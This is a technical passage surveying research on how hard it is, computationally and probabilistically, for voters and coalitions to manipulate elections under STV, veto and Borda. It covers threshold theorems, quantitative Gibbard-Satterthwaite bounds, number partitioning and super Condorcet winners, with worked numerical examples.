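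The other half, that small coalitions are powerless, fails for some anonymous rules. One such rule numbers the candidates from 1 to m, adds up the numbers of all voters' first choices, and elects the candidate whose number matches the remainder on division by m (candidate m if the remainder is 0). Any single voter can then elect any candidate. Mossel and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a generalized scoring rule. For these rules, the chance that any coalition of c√n voters can change the result is at most a constant times c. For every fixed c > 0, the limit of this chance as n grows lies strictly between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with c.

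Xia shows that under impartial culture and many common rules, including STV, the chance that some coalition of at most B of the n voters can manipulate is of order B/√n until it levels off, so each extra member adds about the same amount. A coalition is much less likely to be able to elect the candidate who would have come last. For positional scoring rules other than veto, with m candidates, the chance of this is only of order (B/√n)^(m−1), even under the vote distribution most favourable to the coalition among those Xia considered. With four candidates and B equal to √n/10, this is 1/1,000, compared with 1/10 for manipulation in general, ignoring constants.

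### What the threshold theorems do not cover

These theorems describe what happens as n grows, and Walsh objects that real electorates are finite and that asymptotic results hide the size of their constants. The formula that Mossel and colleagues give shows how large a constant can be. For a coalition of c√n voters to be able to elect any candidate with probability 1 − η, it is enough that

c = (4/δ) · ln(2·m!/η) · (√ln(2m/η) + √ln(2/w))

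Under impartial culture with three candidates, δ is 1/6 and w is about 1/3. The theorem then requires c ≈ 386 for a 90% chance, and a coalition of 386√n is smaller than the electorate only if there are more than about 149,000 voters. With ten candidates, c is about a billion, so the coalition is smaller than the electorate only above about 10^18 voters. The true constants must be far smaller, since Walsh's experiments with coalitions found the transition near k = √n. The evidence for elections of realistic size therefore comes from those experiments rather than from the theorem.

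The threshold also depends on the candidates being about equally popular. If p is expected to win 45% of 10,000 votes in a two-way race, the expected gap is 1,000 votes, ten times √n. The gap grows in proportion to n, and so does the coalition needed to close it. Xia's general theorem covers such cases, where the chance of success stays exponentially small until the coalition reaches a fixed fraction of the electorate.

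The independence of the ballots matters for the same reason. Xia also considered an adversary who sees the random ballots and may alter a fixed fraction of them, however small, before the coalition acts. With such an adversary, the chance of manipulation under many common rules no longer falls as n grows, because a fixed fraction of the ballots eventually far exceeds √n.

The theorem of Mossel and colleagues assumes, like the formal manipulation problem, that a fixed group casts whatever ballots elect p, whether or not its members like p. If every member must instead prefer the new winner, some STV elections are safe from coalitions of any size. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* defines a super Condorcet winner as a candidate c who has more than the average number of first places in every set of two or more candidates that includes c.

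Such a candidate c wins under STV, and no coalition of this kind can replace c with another candidate b. Its members all prefer b to c, so while b is standing, none of their sincere ballots counts for c, and changing them cannot lower c's total. So c stays above the average in every round and is never eliminated.

In large elections with n voters under impartial culture, some coalition of only slightly more than √n voters can almost always manipulate the result if there is no super Condorcet winner. The limiting probability that some coalition can manipulate STV is therefore 16.9% with three candidates, 34.7% with four and 96.2% with fourteen. For plurality and Borda, it is 100% with three or more candidates.

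Whether the transition is smooth depends on which parameter varies. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) places no limit on coalition size and varies how concentrated the voters' rankings are. In its simulations of plurality with four candidates, the probability that a coalition can manipulate changes more steeply with concentration as n grows, and in the limit the change becomes a step. Below a critical level of concentration, plurality is no longer resistant to coalitional manipulation.

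### Random ballots

Another group of theorems concerns how often a single voter gains by changing their ballot at random. All ballots are first drawn at random under impartial culture, and then one voter's ballot is replaced with another random one. The change succeeds if the voter's original ranking places the new winner above the old one. In the running example, the eleventh voter would succeed one time in three, since two of the six possible ballots elect p.

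Manipulation must be rare under rules that are close to a dictatorship or that almost always choose between the same two candidates. The theorems therefore use a rule's distance ε from these exceptions, defined as the fraction of profiles whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule that only ever elects one of two candidates. For STV with m candidates and many voters, ε is about 1 − 2/m, because the nearest exceptions are the two-candidate rules, and turning STV into one of them means changing the winner of every profile that one of the other m − 2 candidates wins.

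Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues proved the first such theorem in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011). Three of them had published an early version in 2008. If there are three candidates and the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, a random ballot by a random voter succeeds with probability at least a constant times ε²/n. Without neutrality, the bound has ε⁶ in place of ε² and an extremely small constant.

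Their proof uses Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns methods that rank candidates by comparing each pair using only voters' preferences between those two. Apart from a few degenerate methods, such as dictatorship, these sometimes produce cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Friedgut and colleagues show that if misreporting preferences rarely benefits a voter, then moving c up or down the ballots rarely changes whether a or b wins. They then use the voting rule to construct a pairwise ranking method that rarely produces cycles. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem imply that only methods close to the degenerate ones produce cycles this rarely, so the original rule must be close to one of the exceptions.

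Friedgut and colleagues point out that this result has no bearing on computational difficulty, because with three candidates a voter can try all six ballots. They conjectured that the result extends to any number of candidates m, with a bound that shrinks only polynomially in m.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved this for neutral rules with at least four candidates. They have the voter pick four candidates in adjacent places on the sincere ballot and shuffle only those. They don't use a completely random ballot because their bound for it contains factors of m!.

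*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) then removed the neutrality condition, which requires a rule to treat all candidates alike. This matters for the STV elections discussed here, because alphabetical tie-breaking favours some candidates. Unequal treatment is hard to avoid, because when two voters disagree about two candidates, a rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike cannot choose between them. A rule may also need to treat candidates differently when the ballot lists someone who cannot take office, such as a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate.

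| Theorem | Candidates | Rules | Guaranteed chance that a random misreport succeeds | With 100 voters, 10 candidates and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | constant × ε²/n | – |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | neutral | ε²/(10^9 n^4 m^34) | 10^−51 |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | any | ε^15/(10^41 n^68 m^167) | 10^−344 |

### What repeated sampling costs

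If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. Because q is at least an inverse polynomial in n and m, this average is at most polynomial, and each attempt takes only two counts of the votes. Manipulations are easy to find in that sense, but the polynomial is enormous. For 100 voters and 10 candidates, the bound from Isaksson and colleagues allows for 10^51 attempts, although a voter has only 3,628,800 possible ballots.

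Repeated sampling also requires drawing a new election for every attempt, which a real voter cannot do. If no ballot helps in the actual election, further attempts will not find one. The voter can, however, test every reordering of four adjacent candidates. There are at most 24(m − 3) of these, or 408 with 20 candidates, so the test takes little computation. The theorem guarantees that at least one voter would succeed this way in some fraction of random elections. For neutral rules, this fraction is at least ε²/(10^4 n^3 m^30), which is ε² × 10^−40 for 100 voters and 10 candidates.

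The true chances are much higher. Mossel and Rácz write that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. For STV with a fixed number of candidates, Xia's rate of 1/√n is far above their 1/n^67. Xia and Conitzer proved a bound of order 1/n for random ballots, which covers STV, again with a fixed number of candidates. Neither result shows how the chance depends on m, which is what matters for computational difficulty.

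Whether a polynomially small chance of manipulation matters depends on the purpose. Cryptographers call a chance negligible only if it eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, so they would reject a cipher that an attacker could break with probability 1/n^4. By that standard, computational hardness fails to protect elections, and Isaksson and colleagues conclude that it "cannot hide manipulations completely". But a person who votes once in an electorate of a million has little use for a method that works in one election in a thousand, let alone one in 10^40. A one-in-a-thousand success rate could matter to software agents that vote thousands of times a day.

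Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why the defence might still work despite the theorem of Isaksson and colleagues. One was that the theorem required neutrality, a requirement Mossel and Rácz have since removed. The other two remain: real votes are not uniformly random, and most voters might have no successful manipulation or be unable to find one. This last reason does not apply under plurality, because when one voter can manipulate, a constant fraction of the electorate usually can. Mossel and Rácz leave open whether as many voters, on average, can manipulate under other anonymous rules.

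### Attempts to show that no rule is usually hard

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm took a different approach, in a paper on the nonexistence of voting rules that are usually hard to manipulate. They described a simple procedure for a coalition:

1. Fill in the coalition's ballots arbitrarily, count the votes and call the winner x.
2. For each other candidate y, have every member rank y first and x last, and count again.
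3. Stop when someone other than x wins.

The procedure finds every candidate the coalition can elect if the election meets two conditions. First, the coalition must be able to elect exactly two candidates. Second, the election must be weakly monotone, which means that for any two candidates x and y, if the coalition can elect y, then x loses when the coalition ranks y first and x last. If x and y are the only two candidates who can win, this ranking therefore elects y.

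Therefore, no rule is usually hard to manipulate if most of its manipulable elections meet both conditions. Conitzer and Sandholm argued that sensible rules should satisfy this requirement, and common rules did so in their experiments. However, the result would not apply to a rule designed to violate the conditions.

STV can violate the second condition even in a small election. In the running example, the eleventh voter can elect a or p, and the sincere ballot elects a. Ranking p first and a last still elects a. The procedure finds a ballot that elects p only by luck, when it tries b as the value of y and produces the ballot b, p, a.

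Procaccia and Rosenschein looked for a kind of probability distribution that would make success more informative. They called it a junta distribution and intended it to be at least as hard as the distributions one would meet in practice. If an algorithm rarely failed on a junta distribution, one could then expect it to do well elsewhere too. Their definition has three basic conditions:

- The problem stays NP-hard when restricted to inputs with positive probability.
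- Both "yes" and "no" answers are reasonably common.
- No input has a probability that is positive but smaller than 1 divided by an exponential of a polynomial in the input's length.

Two more conditions are specific to voting. For weighted coalitions under scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates, Procaccia and Rosenschein gave a greedy algorithm that fails with probability at most an inverse polynomial in n when instances are drawn from a distribution that meets all the conditions.

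Gábor Erdélyi and co-authors showed in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) that the three basic conditions are too weak. They constructed a distribution that satisfies all three, yet a fast algorithm solves SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, on it with very few errors. The same argument, which also appears in *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying*, works for many other NP-complete problems.

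For example, suppose a distribution over formulas of length N splits probability 1 − 1/N² equally between obviously satisfiable and obviously unsatisfiable formulas, and spreads the remaining 1/N² over all the others. The hard formulas still have positive probability, both answers are common, and no probability is too small. An algorithm that recognises the obvious formulas and guesses on the rest is wrong with probability at most 1/N².

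Since few people believe that SAT is easy in any meaningful sense, Erdélyi and co-authors conclude that applying the idea to NP-complete problems in general would almost certainly require more conditions. Their construction removes a general reason to think that success on one junta distribution carries over to others, but it doesn't refute the greedy algorithm's success under scoring rules, where the two extra conditions also apply.

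### Manipulable elections and the limits on heuristics

Manipulating a rule can be easy on average simply because the answer is nearly always "no". Suppose a single STV voter wants candidate p to win, and an algorithm ranks p first on that voter's ballot, counts the votes once, and answers "yes" if p wins and "no" otherwise. Under impartial culture with n voters and a fixed number of candidates, the algorithm is wrong only when one ballot can change the winner, which happens with probability of order 1/√n. With a million voters, it would be right roughly 99.9% of the time, ignoring constant factors. Yet it is wrong in every election where p can win only if the manipulator ranks someone else first, which is where a manipulator needs help finding a ballot.

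For this reason, the average difficulty of finding a manipulation over all elections is a separate question from the average difficulty over manipulable elections. The threshold theorems address the average over all elections, while Conitzer and Sandholm's result addresses the average over manipulable elections only when its two conditions hold.

For a single STV voter, the second question has a partial answer. In a large electorate with few candidates, the search for a manipulation is usually short even when one exists, because manipulable elections seldom have more than one near tie. This argument does not extend to a coalition of about √n voters. Under impartial culture, the gaps between candidates are also of order √n, so such a coalition may be able to change who is eliminated in nearly every round.

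Lane Hemaspaandra and Ryan Williams explained in a 2012 survey of heuristic algorithms that if a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem gave wrong answers on only polynomially many inputs of each length, then P would equal NP. So unless P = NP, no polynomial in the input length can bound the number of errors that a polynomial-time heuristic for STV manipulation makes.

The same limit applies to exact algorithms, which never give a wrong answer but can take too long. Stopping the STV search after m^10·n steps and answering "no" if it has not finished gives a fast heuristic that can be wrong only on elections where the full search would have run longer. Unless P = NP, the number of elections that exceed this time limit, or any other polynomial one, must also grow faster than any polynomial.

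This still allows failures to be extremely rare, because the number of possible profiles grows so fast. With 10 candidates and 100 voters there are about 10^656 profiles. A heuristic that failed on one profile in 10^100 would fail on 10^556 of them, yet no feasible experiment on random votes would find one.

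## Weighted votes under the veto rule and where hard cases lie

Random sampling would never find failures that rare, so hard elections have to be constructed. This is easiest under the veto rule with three candidates and a coalition whose ballots carry different weights. The candidate with the smallest total weight of vetoes wins, and there are no elimination rounds or long rankings. Vetoing the coalition's preferred candidate, p, never helps p, so each member only has to choose which of the two rivals to veto. The problem is still NP-complete, and all of the difficulty comes from dividing the weights between the two rivals.

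### From vetoes to number partitioning

Suppose the other voters have cast vetoes with a total weight of 4 against a, 2 against b and 7 against p. A coalition of three voters, with weights 3, 3 and 2, wants p to win.

| Weights used against a | Weights used against b | Total for a | Total for b | Total for p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | p, on a favourable tie |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | a |
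| 3, 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 | b |
| 3, 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | b |
| 3, 3, 2 | none | 12 | 2 | 7 | b |
| none | 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 10 | 7 | a |

Both rivals must reach 7. Candidate a needs 3 more and b needs 5 more. The coalition's total weight is 8, so it must give exactly 3 to a and 5 to b.

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, showed that every such election is a case of number partitioning, the task of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. Let V_a, V_b and V_p be the existing vetoes against each candidate and W the coalition's total weight. Add one extra number, |V_a − V_b|, to the list of coalition weights. Then p can win exactly when the longer list splits into two groups whose sums differ by at most

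V_a + V_b − 2V_p + W

This limit is the coalition's slack, the weight it has left over after bringing both rivals up to p's total. In the example, the extra number is 2 and the slack is 4 + 2 − 14 + 8 = 0, so the list 3, 3, 2, 2 has to split into two groups with equal sums. Putting a 3 and a 2 in each group achieves this.

The extra number represents the head start of the rival with more vetoes, here a. Once it is in a's group, both rivals effectively start from b's total of 2, and each finishes at 2 plus the sum of its group. Candidate p wins if the smaller group is large enough. Since the two sums add up to a fixed total, a minimum for the smaller one is the same thing as a maximum for the difference. (One line of Walsh's printed proof counts W twice. That would raise the limit in the example to 8 and accept five of the six divisions, four of them wrongly, but the theorem itself is correct.)

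With m candidates, a coalition under veto has to partition its weights into m − 1 groups, one for each of p's rivals. Walsh adds that manipulating any three-candidate rule that awards points by place, such as Borda, also reduces to a two-way partition. Other scoring rules with more than three candidates seem to need different methods.

### How the partitioning search works

Walsh solved these problems with an algorithm that Richard Korf published in 1995. *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Mertens, 2003) explains it with the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. A greedy method takes the numbers in decreasing order and puts each one in the group with the smaller sum so far. The resulting sums are 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 and 7 + 6 = 13, a difference of 4.

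The differencing method does better. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which puts them in opposite groups without deciding which group each joins. The list becomes 6, 5, 4, 1, then 4, 1, 1, then 3, 1, and finally 2, which is the difference between the totals of the two groups, 8 + 6 and 7 + 5 + 4.

Korf's algorithm starts with this attempt and backtracks if the result isn't good enough. At each step it can instead replace the two largest numbers with their sum, which puts them in the same group. Doing this at the first step gives 15, 6, 5, 4. The largest number now equals the sum of the others, so the search stops with a perfect split, 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4. The algorithm also stops branching when four or fewer numbers remain, because plain differencing is then always optimal.

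The search still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it solves the veto example on the first branch, where 3 and 3 cancel and then 2 and 2 cancel.

### Random vetoes

In Walsh's experiments, n voters each vetoed one of the three candidates at random, with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum w. The electorates ranged from 36 to 196 voters, and the 2009 paper used 10,000 elections for each data point. When Walsh plotted the coalition's chance of electing p against k/√n, the curves for electorates of different sizes coincided, as the √n threshold suggests. The formula 1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n) fitted them well.

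Walsh left the derivation of this formula open. For large n, one can calculate the chance directly by treating the veto totals as normally distributed and assuming the coalition can divide its weight as finely as it likes. Candidate p then wins whenever W covers both shortfalls.

| k/√n | Coalition size if n = 100 | Walsh's fitted formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
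| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 54% |
| 1 | 10 | 75% | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 91% | 89% |
| 3 | 30 | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 50 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The exponential formula is therefore a convenient summary but probably not the exact limit. Either way, the chance rises gradually, with no sharp step.

Walsh measured the search effort with weights drawn from 0 to 2^k, which gives each weight about one binary digit per coalition member. Random partitioning problems are hardest when the numbers are about that long, so this should be a severe test. Yet most searches took a single branch, and the plotted averages all lie between 1 and 1.05 branches, even where k was close to √n and the outcome was most uncertain.

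Changing the maximum weight from 2^8 to 2^16 made no visible difference to the chance of success or the search effort. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution also made no visible difference, whatever the mean and variance.

Walsh compares this with the search for a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to its start. A random network with few links usually has a node with fewer than two links, which rules out such a route. Once every node has at least two links, there are usually so many routes that a simple method finds one. The problem is NP-complete, but both answers are easy to find near the point where the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

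### Why hard cases are rare

Walsh gave a heuristic argument for the low counts. If both rivals have at least as many vetoes as p, p wins as long as the coalition doesn't veto p. If only one rival has fewer vetoes than p, the whole coalition should veto that rival. The coalition needs to consider how to divide its weights between the rivals only when both have fewer vetoes than p.

In that case the coalition must cover a combined shortfall of d = 2V_p − V_a − V_b. A random voter raises d by twice the voter's weight with probability 1/3 and lowers it by the voter's weight with probability 2/3. The average change is zero and the variance is 2w²/3, so after n voters the standard deviation of d is w√(2n/3). The coalition's total weight averages kw/2.

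With 10,000 voters and 100 manipulators, d has a standard deviation of about 82w and the coalition's weight is about 50w, so the slack, W − d, is usually tens of times the largest single weight in magnitude. If the slack is negative, p cannot win, and if it is positive, almost any sensible division works.

A hard case needs a slack that is positive but tiny. The best split of k random weights typically leaves a difference of order w√k/2^k. Walsh assumed that partitioning is hard only if the number of digits in the weights grows in proportion to k, and took hard cases to be those with a slack between 0 and a constant times √k. Since d is spread over a range of order w√n, the chance of landing there is of order √k/(w√n). For k proportional to √n and w near 2^k, this comes to

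1/(√k · 2^k)

Trying every division takes about 2^k steps, so such cases would add only about 1/√k steps to the average. (Walsh's variance for the coalition's weight is eight times too large, which doesn't affect this result.)

Walsh stressed that the argument is only heuristic. It replaces sums with integrals, applies limit theorems to coalitions that may be small, and assumes that the hard cases all lie in that narrow interval. Only the experiments and informal reasoning support the last assumption.

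More recent work on partitioning suggests that the interval is too narrow. For 100 random weights, the best split typically leaves a difference of around 10^−29 of the maximum weight, while the differencing method leaves about 2 × 10^−7, according to Mertens's formula. When the slack falls between these values, a good enough split almost certainly exists, but no known fast method finds it.

Mallarapu and Sellke (2025) give evidence that this gap is real in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem*. They prove that algorithms built from functions that each depend on at most D of the weights fail to get the difference much below 2^−D. Researchers often use this class as a stand-in for all algorithms with a running time of roughly e^D. If that stand-in is accurate, few algorithms can improve on the obvious method of splitting most of the weights quickly and trying every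 arrangement of the rest.

For 10,000 voters and 100 manipulators, the chance that the slack falls in the wider range is roughly one in a billion, compared with about 3 in 10^32 for a slack below the best possible split. Hard cases are therefore much more common than Walsh's argument implies, but still far too rare to protect an election. Average effort should also stay low, because halving the slack roughly doubles the work of the obvious method but halves the chance of a slack that small.

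### Hung elections

The rarity argument also suggests that removing the slack can make a case hard. In what Walsh calls a "hung" election, every voter outside the coalition vetoes p, and the coalition's total weight is exactly twice that of the other voters. The rivals start with no vetoes and the slack is zero, so p wins only if the coalition divides its weight exactly in half.

For example, suppose the other voters have a total weight of 15 and all veto p, and the coalition's weights are 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Each of the two rivals needs vetoes with a total weight of 15, so the coalition must split its weights into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4. The greedy and differencing attempts both miss this split.

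Conitzer and colleagues had used nearly the same election to prove that manipulation under veto is NP-complete. In their version, the outside voters have a total weight one less than half the coalition's, and every coalition member has an even weight. An equal split of the coalition's weight then elects p without a tie, so the proof doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

Walsh generated hung elections with 6, 12, 18 and 24 manipulators and varied w. The chance of success fell quickly from near 1 to near 0 around log2(w)/k = 1, a sharp threshold that the random elections did not show. The number of branches rose steeply around the same point.

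Counting the possible divisions explains where the threshold lies. There are 2^k ways to divide the k weights between two sides, and the differences between the sides spread over a range of order w√k. If w is much smaller than 2^k, many divisions must give a difference of zero, and if it is much larger, probably none does. The more exact formula in Mertens gives a threshold of about 22 binary digits for 24 weights, or log2(w)/k ≈ 0.92.

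Mertens also shows that when the numbers were random and their length was fixed at 20 binary digits, the average search grew exponentially until there were about 23 numbers and then began to shrink. With more than 80 numbers, the first attempt nearly always gave a perfect split, so adding members to a coalition can make its problem easier.

On the other side of the threshold, the search is long and usually no perfect split exists. Most of the effort goes into proving this, and without a perfect split the coalition could not elect p even with unlimited computing power. Computational difficulty protects the result only in hung elections near or somewhat below the threshold, where a perfect split exists but is hard to find.

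Even for these searches, Walsh's plotted averages stay below 100,000 branches, which a computer can explore almost instantly. The averages are evidence that search effort grows rapidly, but a coalition would need many more than 24 members before the search became impractical.

### One more voter

Walsh then added a single voter who vetoed one of the three candidates at random. When this voter's weight came from the same range as the manipulators' weights, the problem became easy again.

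In the example, suppose the additional voter has weight 3 and vetoes a. The coalition now needs to put only 12 of its veto weight on a, but still 15 on b. The greedy division, which failed before, puts 17 on b and 13 on a, so p wins. If the additional voter vetoes p instead, the coalition needs to put 18 on each rival. That takes a weight of 36, and the coalition has only 30, so no search is needed to show that p cannot win.

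By the formula for the differencing method, a slack of about a thousandth of w should usually be enough for the first attempt to succeed with 24 manipulators. This figure is rough because the formula describes long lists, but it suggests that an additional voter with far less weight than a typical manipulator could remove most of the difficulty.

Walsh concluded that hard veto elections occur only when votes are highly correlated, but the slack calculation shows that correlation alone doesn't make an election hard. If every outside voter vetoes p, the votes are perfectly correlated, yet a coalition of a few dozen members with varied weights should find a winning division at once if its total weight is 1% more than twice that of the outside voters. The hardness comes from an exact balance of weights, which can also arise without complete agreement among the outside voters.

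### Shareholder meetings and assemblies

None of Walsh's veto experiments used weights or votes from an actual shareholder meeting or assembly. Real shareholdings usually include a few large owners and many small ones, and parties or allied investors vote as blocs. This leaves few independent decisions, so the normal approximation behind the rarity argument may fail.

This has limited practical importance because real weights have too few digits to make the problem hard. Suppose a company has ten billion shares, so that no holding needs more than 34 binary digits. The method described earlier for small weights, which records every total the coalition's members can reach, then needs a 1.25-gigabyte table, with one bit for each total from zero to ten billion. For a coalition of a thousand members, it takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The method works for every set of holdings, including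 a perfectly hung vote.

Theoretical methods are faster still. Jin and Mao (2026), in *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time*, solve the more general problem of reaching any given total, and their running time grows almost linearly with the largest weight. They called this nearly the best possible, assuming a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis itself was disproved later the same month, so the strong form is false too.

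Jin and Mao also explain why large random lists are easy. When the numbers aren't too long, their sums fill the middle of the range without gaps, so a big coalition can divide its weight in almost any proportion. Specially structured lists can leave gaps throughout the range. This happens, for example, when every holding is a multiple of 100, but dividing everything by 100 makes the numbers shorter and the search easier.

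Manipulations by small coalitions are easy to find, whatever the members' weights. An algorithm can split the k members into two halves, list all the totals each half can reach, and look for a matching pair. This takes about 2^(k/2) steps, or about a billion for 60 members, instead of 2^k. That exponent was the best known from 1974 until October 2026, when OpenAI released an algorithm that takes 2^(0.49k) steps. Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently reached an exponent of about 0.499998k. Neither improvement matters much for 60 members, but both show that 2^(k/2) is not a lower bound for the problem.

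The problem would be computationally infeasible only if a coalition had roughly 100 or more members with weights of about 100 binary digits, or 30 decimal digits. No share register contains such a coalition. Even if a voting system allowed weights that long, an exact balance would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Exact balances are common in small assemblies, but the weights there are short. Someone could still design an election with long weights and an exact balance, as the NP-hardness proof does, but they would have to know the coalition's weights in advance and keep every other voter from upsetting the balance.

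## Coalitions of unweighted voters under STV and Borda

When every ballot counts equally, a coalition only has to decide how many of its members cast each ranking. Under STV, the members can split their votes to save several candidates from elimination in the same round, which a single voter cannot do.

In the following election with 21 voters, two voters can together achieve a result that neither can achieve alone. As before, when candidates tie, the alphabetically last of them drops out.

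| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | p, w, a, b |
| 5 | w, p, a, b |
| 4 | a, w, p, b |
| 4 | b, w, p, a |

If everyone votes sincerely, a and b tie for last place with four votes each, and b drops out. Its ballots pass to w. Then a drops out, and w beats p 13 to 8. Suppose instead that two of p's supporters coordinate, one ranking a first and the other b. Candidates a, b and w then have five votes each, and p has six. Candidate w drops out, its five ballots pass to p, and p has a majority with 11 votes.

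If only one of the two ranks a first, b is alone in last place and drops out as before, and w still wins. Ranking b first also fails, because a then drops out and its ballots pass to w.

### Testing every elimination order

Coleman and Teague's *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (2007) gave the exact method for STV coalitions mentioned earlier, which was still the best known in May 2026. It works by enumeration and, according to Walsh, takes O(m!(n + mk)) steps for m candidates, n outside voters and k manipulators. The factor m! is the number of orders in which the candidates can be eliminated.

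One can test a single order by going through the count round by round, committing the coalition's votes as late as possible:

1. Add up the outside ballots and any coalition votes already committed to a candidate.
2. Give every candidate who would finish below the one due to drop out just enough uncommitted votes to survive.
3. If the coalition runs out of votes, the order is impossible. Otherwise, eliminate the candidate, and any coalition votes committed to that candidate become available again.

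As in the single-voter search, waiting to commit a vote never hurts the manipulators.

The example has 19 outside voters, and p wins in six of the 24 possible orders. Those six orders require very different numbers of coalition votes.

| Order of elimination | Coalition votes needed | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| w, b, a | 2 | one each to a and b in round 1 |
| w, a, b | 3 | the same two, and one more to b in round 2 |
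| b, a, w | 7 | all to p by round 3 |
| a, b, w | 7 | one to b in round 1, then all to p |
| b, w, a | 8 | five to a and three to p by round 2 |
| a, w, b | 8 | five to b and three to p by round 2 |

A coalition of two can therefore bring about only the first order.

Enumerating every order soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. With 10 candidates, 10,000 outside voters and 100 manipulators, the formula gives about 40 billion steps, or 40 seconds at a billion steps per second. With 20 candidates, the same computer would need more than 900,000 years, whereas the 1.62^m search for a single voter makes at most 28,655 calls.

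A single manipulator can choose between at most two candidates for elimination in any STV round. A coalition of k voters can choose among up to k + 1, and may still have votes free for the next round.

A program can often do less work than this, because once the coalition runs out of votes partway through an order, the program can skip every order that begins the same way. Walsh measured the search effort for a single voter, but nobody appears to have published node counts for a coalition.

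Coleman and Teague also showed that STV manipulation takes polynomial time when the number of voters is fixed, as it does when the number of candidates is fixed. They tested a heuristic and concluded that it "would not usually be effective". This is weak evidence that coalitions face a harder task than single voters do, since a different heuristic might do better.

### Coalitions that vote in unison

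The single-voter search also works for a coalition whose members all cast the same ballot, so Walsh used it to measure how coalition size affects manipulation. Each election had equal numbers of candidates and voters outside the coalition, from 4 to 64 of each. Walsh drew the votes under impartial culture and chose the target candidate at random.

The coalition could elect the target about half the time when k was close to √n, which is also where the transition occurs according to the theorems. The chance of success rose smoothly with k/√n, and the curve was no steeper in larger elections.

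Search effort fell as the coalition grew. The hardest elections had coalitions smaller than √n with little chance of success. As with a single manipulator, these elections were not near the transition.

The fall occurs partly because larger coalitions can complete fewer locks on each branch of the search. When a coalition of k saves a candidate who has s votes, that candidate can drop out only after every other remaining candidate has at least s + k. Each completed lock therefore raises the lowest total by at least k, instead of by one. With this change, the earlier argument limits any branch to about √(2n/k) completed locks. With 64 outside voters, the limit is 11 for a single manipulator and 4 for a coalition of eight. Larger coalitions also succeed more often, and the modified search stops at its first success.

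Walsh notes that unison voting ignores more complex manipulations, but considers it a reasonable restriction if a coalition wants to keep both its computation and its communication simple. The restriction can hide real opportunities. In the 21-voter example, the two manipulators cannot elect p with any shared ballot:

- If both rank a first, b drops out and w rises to nine votes. Candidates a and p then tie for last place with six, and w wins whichever of them goes.
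- Ranking b first fails in the same way.
- If both rank p or w first, w wins as before.

A coalition often has to split its votes to keep a popular candidate out of a later round. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* gives an example under plurality with runoff, where only the two candidates with the most first places reach a second round. Suppose c wins a large election with four nearly equal candidates, and the half of the electorate that prefers a to c forms a coalition. If all its members vote for a, c still reaches the runoff and can win. If 70% of them vote for a and 30% for another candidate b, the first-round shares are about 35% for a, 27.5% for b and 25% for c. Candidate c then misses the runoff, and a beats b with about 52% of the vote.

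With four or more candidates, this strategy works in almost every large election under impartial culture. Unison success rates are therefore lower bounds on how often a coalition can succeed, and if the unison search finds no manipulation, the election may still be manipulable.

### Proving that no coalition can succeed

One such proof is the existence of a super Condorcet winner, a concept François Durand introduced in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. A super Condorcet winner must have more first places than average in every set of candidates that includes them, whereas an ordinary Condorcet winner only has to beat each rival head to head.

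*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) gives an example with 11 voters. Five rank the candidates b, a, c; four rank them a, c, b; and two rank them c, a, b. Under STV, c is eliminated first and a then beats b by six to five.

| Candidates standing | First places for a | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 3.67 |
| a, b | 6 | 5.5 |
| a, c | 9 | 5.5 |

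Candidate a is above the average in all three sets, so no coalition can replace a with someone its members prefer. For example, the only voters who prefer b to a are the five who rank b first. Whatever they do, a has four first places in the first round. The other seven votes cannot give both b and c at least four, so b or c is eliminated first. If b is eliminated, the coalition has failed, and if c is eliminated, a beats b by six to five.

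The same ballots are easy to manipulate under plurality. Candidate b wins with five votes, but the two voters who rank c first prefer a to b and can elect a by voting for a instead of c.

A winner can fail the test in just one set. In the 21-voter example, w belongs to seven sets of two or more candidates and is above the average in six of them. In the seventh, the full set, w has 5 first places and the average is 5.25. The coalition exploits this shortfall by raising a and b until w is tied for last.

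With m candidates, the test covers 2^(m−1) − 1 sets, compared with m! elimination orders. For 20 candidates, that is 524,287 sets and 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Finding a super Condorcet winner shows that the election is safe, but a negative result can be inconclusive because some elections without such a winner are also safe.

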